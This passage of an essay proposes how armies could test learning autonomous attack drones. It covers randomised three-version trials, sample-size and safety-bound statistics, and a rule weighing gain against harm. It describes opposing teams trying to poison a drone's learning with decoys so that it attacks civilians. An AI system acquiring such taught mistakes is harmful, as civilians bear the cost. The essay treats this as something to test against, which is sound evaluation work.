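The testers would build one drone in three versions, with the same airframe, camera and starting weights. The first version stays frozen. Engineers retrain the second on the footage it brings back and release each new model as soon as it passes their tests. The third learns in flight. All three carry the same run-time assurance, so that the effects of better safeguards aren't mistaken for the effects of better learning.

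An opposing team then tries to defeat them. It may use tyres, nets, paint, decoys, jamming or anything else a real enemy could afford. Each version should face its own opposing team, so the army can see how an enemy reacts when a disguise fails quickly. The army would repeat the contest many times with different teams and assign versions to teams at random. Otherwise one unusually inventive team could make a good version look bad.

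In the first phase, the teams don't know which version they face. In the second, a team knows that it is fighting a learning drone, receives a "captured" one to experiment on, and gets points for teaching the other drones a specific mistake, such as ignoring real tanks or attacking tractors. In a war, an enemy would eventually know that the drones learn and have a captured one to study.

Testers place every tank and tractor themselves, so they know which is which. The drone must not have access to that information and should learn only from the signals it would have in combat. Inert warheads don't set anything on fire, so the testers would have to simulate the smoke, including smoke from tractors. Otherwise, the drone would get much better feedback in the test than it would in combat.

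The contest should also last as long as the intended mission. The self-taught image model beat a frozen one over a normal test but lost to it over a run 20 times as long, so it would have passed a short trial. If the army wants a ground robot that can operate alone for three weeks, the trial should run for three weeks, with the robot learning throughout.

Everyone should agree on the measures before the first flight. If analysts check 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one false improvement. The main comparison should be between in-field learning and gated updates, because beating a frozen model proves little. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a US think tank's study of military AI testing, recommends turning broad principles into performance figures that testers can assess. It also recommends that testers and developers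 share validated simulators, perhaps with common models of the adversary. Simulators would supply far more engagements than a test range can, but developers will train against any adversary model they have seen, so simulation can't replace the live opposing team.

### How many engagements would it take?

To tell hit rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, each version needs roughly this many independent engagements:

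$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the versions were equally good, the trial would produce a significant difference only 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a difference of the stated size if it exists. For 70% and 60%, $n$ is $7.84\times0.45/0.01$, or about 350.

| Hit rates to tell apart | Engagements per version |
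|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 90 |
| 70% and 60% | 350 |
| 70% and 65% | 1,370 |
| Update-delay model, new tactics every 2 days (69% and 50%) | 100 |
| Update-delay model, new tactics every 14 days (70% and 67%) | 4,500 |

A trial needs the fewest engagements where learning would help most. If an army needs thousands of engagements to detect the benefit, the benefit is probably too small to justify much risk. But finding no difference in a smaller trial would not show that there was none. If two versions each flew 350 engagements and both hit 65% of the time, the true difference could still be about 7 points in either direction.

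These figures assume that engagements are independent, but they aren't quite, because thirty attacks against the same team in the same fortnight share the team's disguises and the weather. If the correlation between results within a contest is only 0.02, an army needs 58% more engagements, or about 550 per version. At 30 engagements per contest, each version needs 19 contests, making 57 in all. Five test ranges working in parallel could finish these two-week contests in about six months. The exercise would be large, but it would cost much less than equipping an army with the wrong weapon.

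### Why safety is harder to show

Hits are common, so evaluators can learn a lot about them from a few hundred engagements. Attacks on civilians should be very rare, and a trial may produce none. Surgeons have the same problem with complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that zero complications in a series of operations does not mean zero risk, and recommended a simple formula for the upper limit of that risk.

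If a weapon fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a weapon completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the results support the claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A single failure raises that upper bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. Even a weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials, so a good weapon can easily fail this test.

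Comparing two versions takes even longer. Distinguishing a wrongful attack rate of 2 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 1,000 requires about 23,500 civilian encounters per version, using the same formula as for hit rates.

Independence matters even more here. If testers fly the drone past 100 tractors 30 times each, and it always treats a given tractor the same way, they have 100 trials and a bound of 3%, rather than 3,000 trials and a bound of 0.1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops a statistical method for when testers can't assume independence. The practical remedy is to test with more kinds of vehicle in more kinds of light.

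A frozen drone can build up its 3,000 trials over a month, but a drone that changes every day can count only the trials of its current version. At 100 trials a day, it may have 36,500 clean trials after a year, yet the bound for the drone that flies tomorrow is still 3%, because only the latest 100 count. If it meets 1,000 civilian vehicles, the evidence can't rule out 30 wrongful attacks, even though the drone might be extremely safe.

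Software tests on stored pictures are much faster than flights. A computer could run 3,000 pictures through each day's version in minutes. These tests are useful, but they don't cover vehicles that nobody has filmed or changes in how the drone flies.

### Could yesterday's tests count today?

Safety engineers give two answers, one cautious and one more generous, to whether trial results still count after the software changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the cautious view that evidence for a reliability claim must come from the same version of the software. Discarding a year of trials after a small change seems wasteful, but a new version can be worse than the last, so a trend towards fewer failures is not enough and each version needs some road testing of its own. Military experience supports this caution. Steckler notes that the American missile defence system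 THAAD, which entered service in 2008, failed tests as recently as 2020 after software upgrades that engineers had made deliberately.

The more generous approach gives old evidence partial credit. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a driverless car that has driven safely through the winter and must now be approved for the summer. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, then calculate the lowest confidence in the car's safety that is consistent with the assumptions and the data. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count as much as about 120 summer ones. With 200 clean summer scenarios, adding 1,000 winter ones raises confidence that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios from 84% to 90%, but further winter driving adds little.

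In that example, the season changes but the car doesn't, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work. As a rough illustration, suppose that a learning drone still kept 12% of its credit after each daily change. With 100 new trials a day, its total credit would never exceed about 114 trials, so the bound would fall only from 3% to 2.6%. The method also requires a reason to believe that the new situation is no worse than the old one, which is the point in dispute for a drone that spent the previous day learning from its own strikes.

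A proven limit on change would do far more. Suppose that engineers can prove that one day of learning makes the drone newly willing to attack at most a share $\delta$ of the civilian vehicles it might meet. If $p_0$ is the failure rate of the tested version, the rate after $t$ days obeys

$$p_t \le p_0 + \delta t$$

If the original version completed 3,000 trials without a failure, $p_0$ is below 0.1%. If $\delta$ is 0.01%, the failure rate is still below 0.2% after ten days. If $\delta$ is 0.1%, the bound after ten days is 1.1%, and the army should reset the drone much sooner. After each reset, the evidence from the original trials applies in full again.

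The size of $\delta$ depends on what the drone is allowed to learn. If it can learn only when to hold fire, $\delta$ is zero, because nothing new can become a target. If it can only lower its tank-score threshold from 0.90 to 0.88 in a day, $\delta$ is also manageable, because testers can count the civilian vehicles that score between those two numbers. Nobody has a comparable proof for a recognition network that is allowed to change all its weights. Engineers could estimate $\delta$ by comparing the old and new versions on stored pictures, but the estimate holds only while the traffic resembles those pictures. The best evidence is therefore for the designs that learn least about disguises.

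Staged release has the same problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a policy in which each expansion of the fleet depends on the confidence built up through safe operation. If each day's learning resets the count of clean flights to zero, the fleet never grows.

### When is the gain worth the risk?

Suppose the trial has produced its numbers. A simple rule is to field the learning version if

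$$G > pH$$

where $G$ is the expected gain over gated updates, $p$ is the added probability of a serious failure and $H$ is the harm that such a failure does. Let the unit be the value of one successful hit, and suppose that an attack on a civilian vehicle does 50 times as much harm as a hit does good. The 50 is invented, and everything below depends on it.

| Enemy changes tactics every | Gain per mission | Highest acceptable $p$ | Clean missions needed to show it |
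|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.19 | 0.38% | 780 |
| 14 days | 0.027 | 0.055% | 5,500 |

The last column again uses the 3/$n$ rule. It is slightly too strict because it counts every failure of the learning drone, including those a gated drone would also have made. Even so, 100 trials per version falls far short of either figure. With $p$ at 3%, the expected harm could be as high as 1.5 per mission, about eight times the gain in the faster war.

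Raising $H$ to 500 makes the acceptable failure rate ten times lower and the trial ten times longer. Testing cannot determine the right value of $H$. A general may choose a lower value than a farmer whose fields are under the flight path, and a country that is losing a war may choose a lower one than a country at peace. Steckler points out that for a nation fighting for survival, fielding a weapon too late can be as deadly as fielding it too soon. That is a legitimate reason for a larger $G$, but an army should write down the numbers before the trial, because it will be tempted to adjust them once it has seen the results.

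### Objections to the rule

An average can depend almost entirely on an event that nobody has seen. If a poisoned lesson spread through the fleet once in 10,000 missions and did 10,000 times as much harm as a hit does good, it would lower the average by 1 per mission, far more than the gain of 0.19. Yet there would be a 74% chance of seeing no such event in 3,000 missions. This kind of disaster is more plausible in a fleet that learns together, because its failures are shared.

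War already produces outcomes like this. Steckler mentions an airstrike on a school in Minab, during the 2026 war with Iran, that killed more than 175 children and teachers and led to a formal investigation. He doesn't attribute the strike to AI. US forces struck thousands of targets in that war, so a test of a few hundred strikes would most likely have included nothing comparable.

The best answer is to limit the harm $H$ instead of trying to measure a tiny probability $p$. If at most 20 drones fly at once, each with one warhead and no way to share lessons, the worst mission has 20 wrongful attacks. If each attack counts as a harm of 50, the total is 1,000, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of that adds only 0.1 to the expected harm per mission. This works for most harms, but a single attack on the wrong side of a border could start a war, and limiting each drone to one attack would not prevent that.

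Other critics deny that destroying any number of tanks can make up for a farmer's death. IHL gives them considerable support. It lets commanders weigh incidental civilian harm against the military advantage of a particular attack, but it also requires them to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian, and a better hit rate doesn't satisfy that duty.

A stricter rule would answer much of this objection. The army would have to show that the learning drone attacks civilians no more often than the gated one, within a small margin, before it could count hits. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. If both versions wrongly attack 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 and the margin is another 1 in 1,000, the test needs about 12,400 civilian encounters per version for 95% confidence and 80% power. Some legal commentators would instead require the weapon to do at least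 as well as a trained human operator. That standard is sensible for many weapons, but in heavy jamming there may be no operator who could have taken the shot.

No trial result would satisfy some people. Steckler quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who calls lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and wants a ban, as do the roughly 270 organisations in the Stop Killer Robots coalition. If someone believes that a machine should never decide to kill a person, better aim gives them no reason to change their mind. But this is an objection to autonomy, so it applies just as much to a frozen autonomous weapon.

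### Which results should change minds?

Supporters of in-field learning should concede that its advantage is small if updates that must pass a check before release, but arrive within a day, score within a few points of it against an unrestricted opposing team. They should abandon a particular design if the opposing team can use a couple of dozen decoys to teach it a mistake of their choosing, because an enemy who can do that controls part of the weapon. They should oppose fleet learning if the drones' mistakes are strongly correlated, even if the average hit rate is excellent.

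People who put containment first should reconsider if the learning drone beats the gated one by 10 points or more over full-length missions, passes the non-inferiority test for civilian harm, resists a team trying to poison its learning, and stays within its limits when that team jams the link and fakes satellite signals. Even then, the drone would need a proven limit on further change, because otherwise the results would apply only to the versions that flew in the trial.

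A mixed result seems more likely than a clear one. In-field learning might help with jamming and navigation but fail the civilian test for target recognition. Keeping the ban only on target recognition could then preserve most of the military benefit supporters want while still addressing the critics' concern.

Some results should not change anyone's mind, such as a high score against ten disguises the developers had already seen, or a video of one successful strike.

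### Where could the evidence come from?

Under Project Agincourt, which Hegseth set up in September 2026, the Pentagon has promised to use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which autonomous weapons to buy in quantity and which to drop. "Evidence will decide outcomes," the project's leaders wrote in an October letter, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The letter gives no start date for operational testing, so there may still be time to add a three-version comparison.

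Existing events could provide some of this evidence. ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused* reports that jamming caused trouble for American drones at a June 2025 trial near Fairbanks, run by the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition scores drones from different makers out of 100. According to Steckler, a Ukrainian drone that its pilot controls through a fibre-optic cable won the first phase with 99.3, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. The scoring included ease of use and speed of production, so it doesn't show how well a drone copes with new disguises. But learning drones could also be compared with cable-controlled ones, because radio jamming doesn't affect the cable link.

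The US Navy could supply evidence about gated updates, because it has shown that it can change combat software during a deployment (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025, *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*). Records of how long each update took and what it broke would make the gated version in the trial more realistic.

The Pentagon is poorly prepared to run such a trial. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was its first AI chief, thinks it "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs continuous updating, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that the Pentagon's test policies for most weapons spending largely omit repeated testing during development and repeated feedback from users. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases are better.

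Staff cuts have made this worse. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that after the 2025 reductions at the Pentagon's independent test office, the remaining officers told auditors that they had more programmes than before, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. This warning does not prove that a bad weapon got through. The office was responsible for 173 programmes. Scanlon's *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that these included only 15 of the roughly 110 on a fast-track purchasing route. A trial with 57 contests would require adding testers rather than cutting them.

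Outsiders may never see the results. By August 2026 the test office had taken its public reports off the open internet, including some that had been available for years. A defence official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That concern is reasonable for a list of disguises that fool a drone, but much weaker for the number of tractors the drone attacked per 1,000 it encountered, which an army could publish without helping anyone hide a tank.

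Incident reports would cover what trials miss if they included the right details. Each report on a wrongful attack should record the software version, what the weapon had learned since its last approval, whether the link was working, and which other drones had learned the same thing. Armies also need to count the encounters that went well, so that they can calculate an error rate. Wrongly attacking ten civilian trucks out of 100 vehicles encountered would be a disaster, but ten out of a million might be better than a human pilot could manage. Investigators should also check a random sample of strikes that the drone recorded as successes. KJZZ reports that officials on six of ten Pentagon AI projects had already identified risks in operational use, so some material already exists. Steckler recommends feedback channels that reward candour, which would help because few officers volunteer reports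 that could end their careers.

One useful measurement can be made without a learning weapon. Ukraine already logs drone strikes and retrains its models. If it also recorded when each new disguise appeared, how far the hit rate fell, and when an update restored it, its engineers could replace the invented numbers in the update-delay model with measured ones. They could also compare units that received an update late because of jamming with units that got it on time. If the hit rate usually recovered before the enemy's next change, an army could skip the 57 contests and spend the money on faster gated updates.
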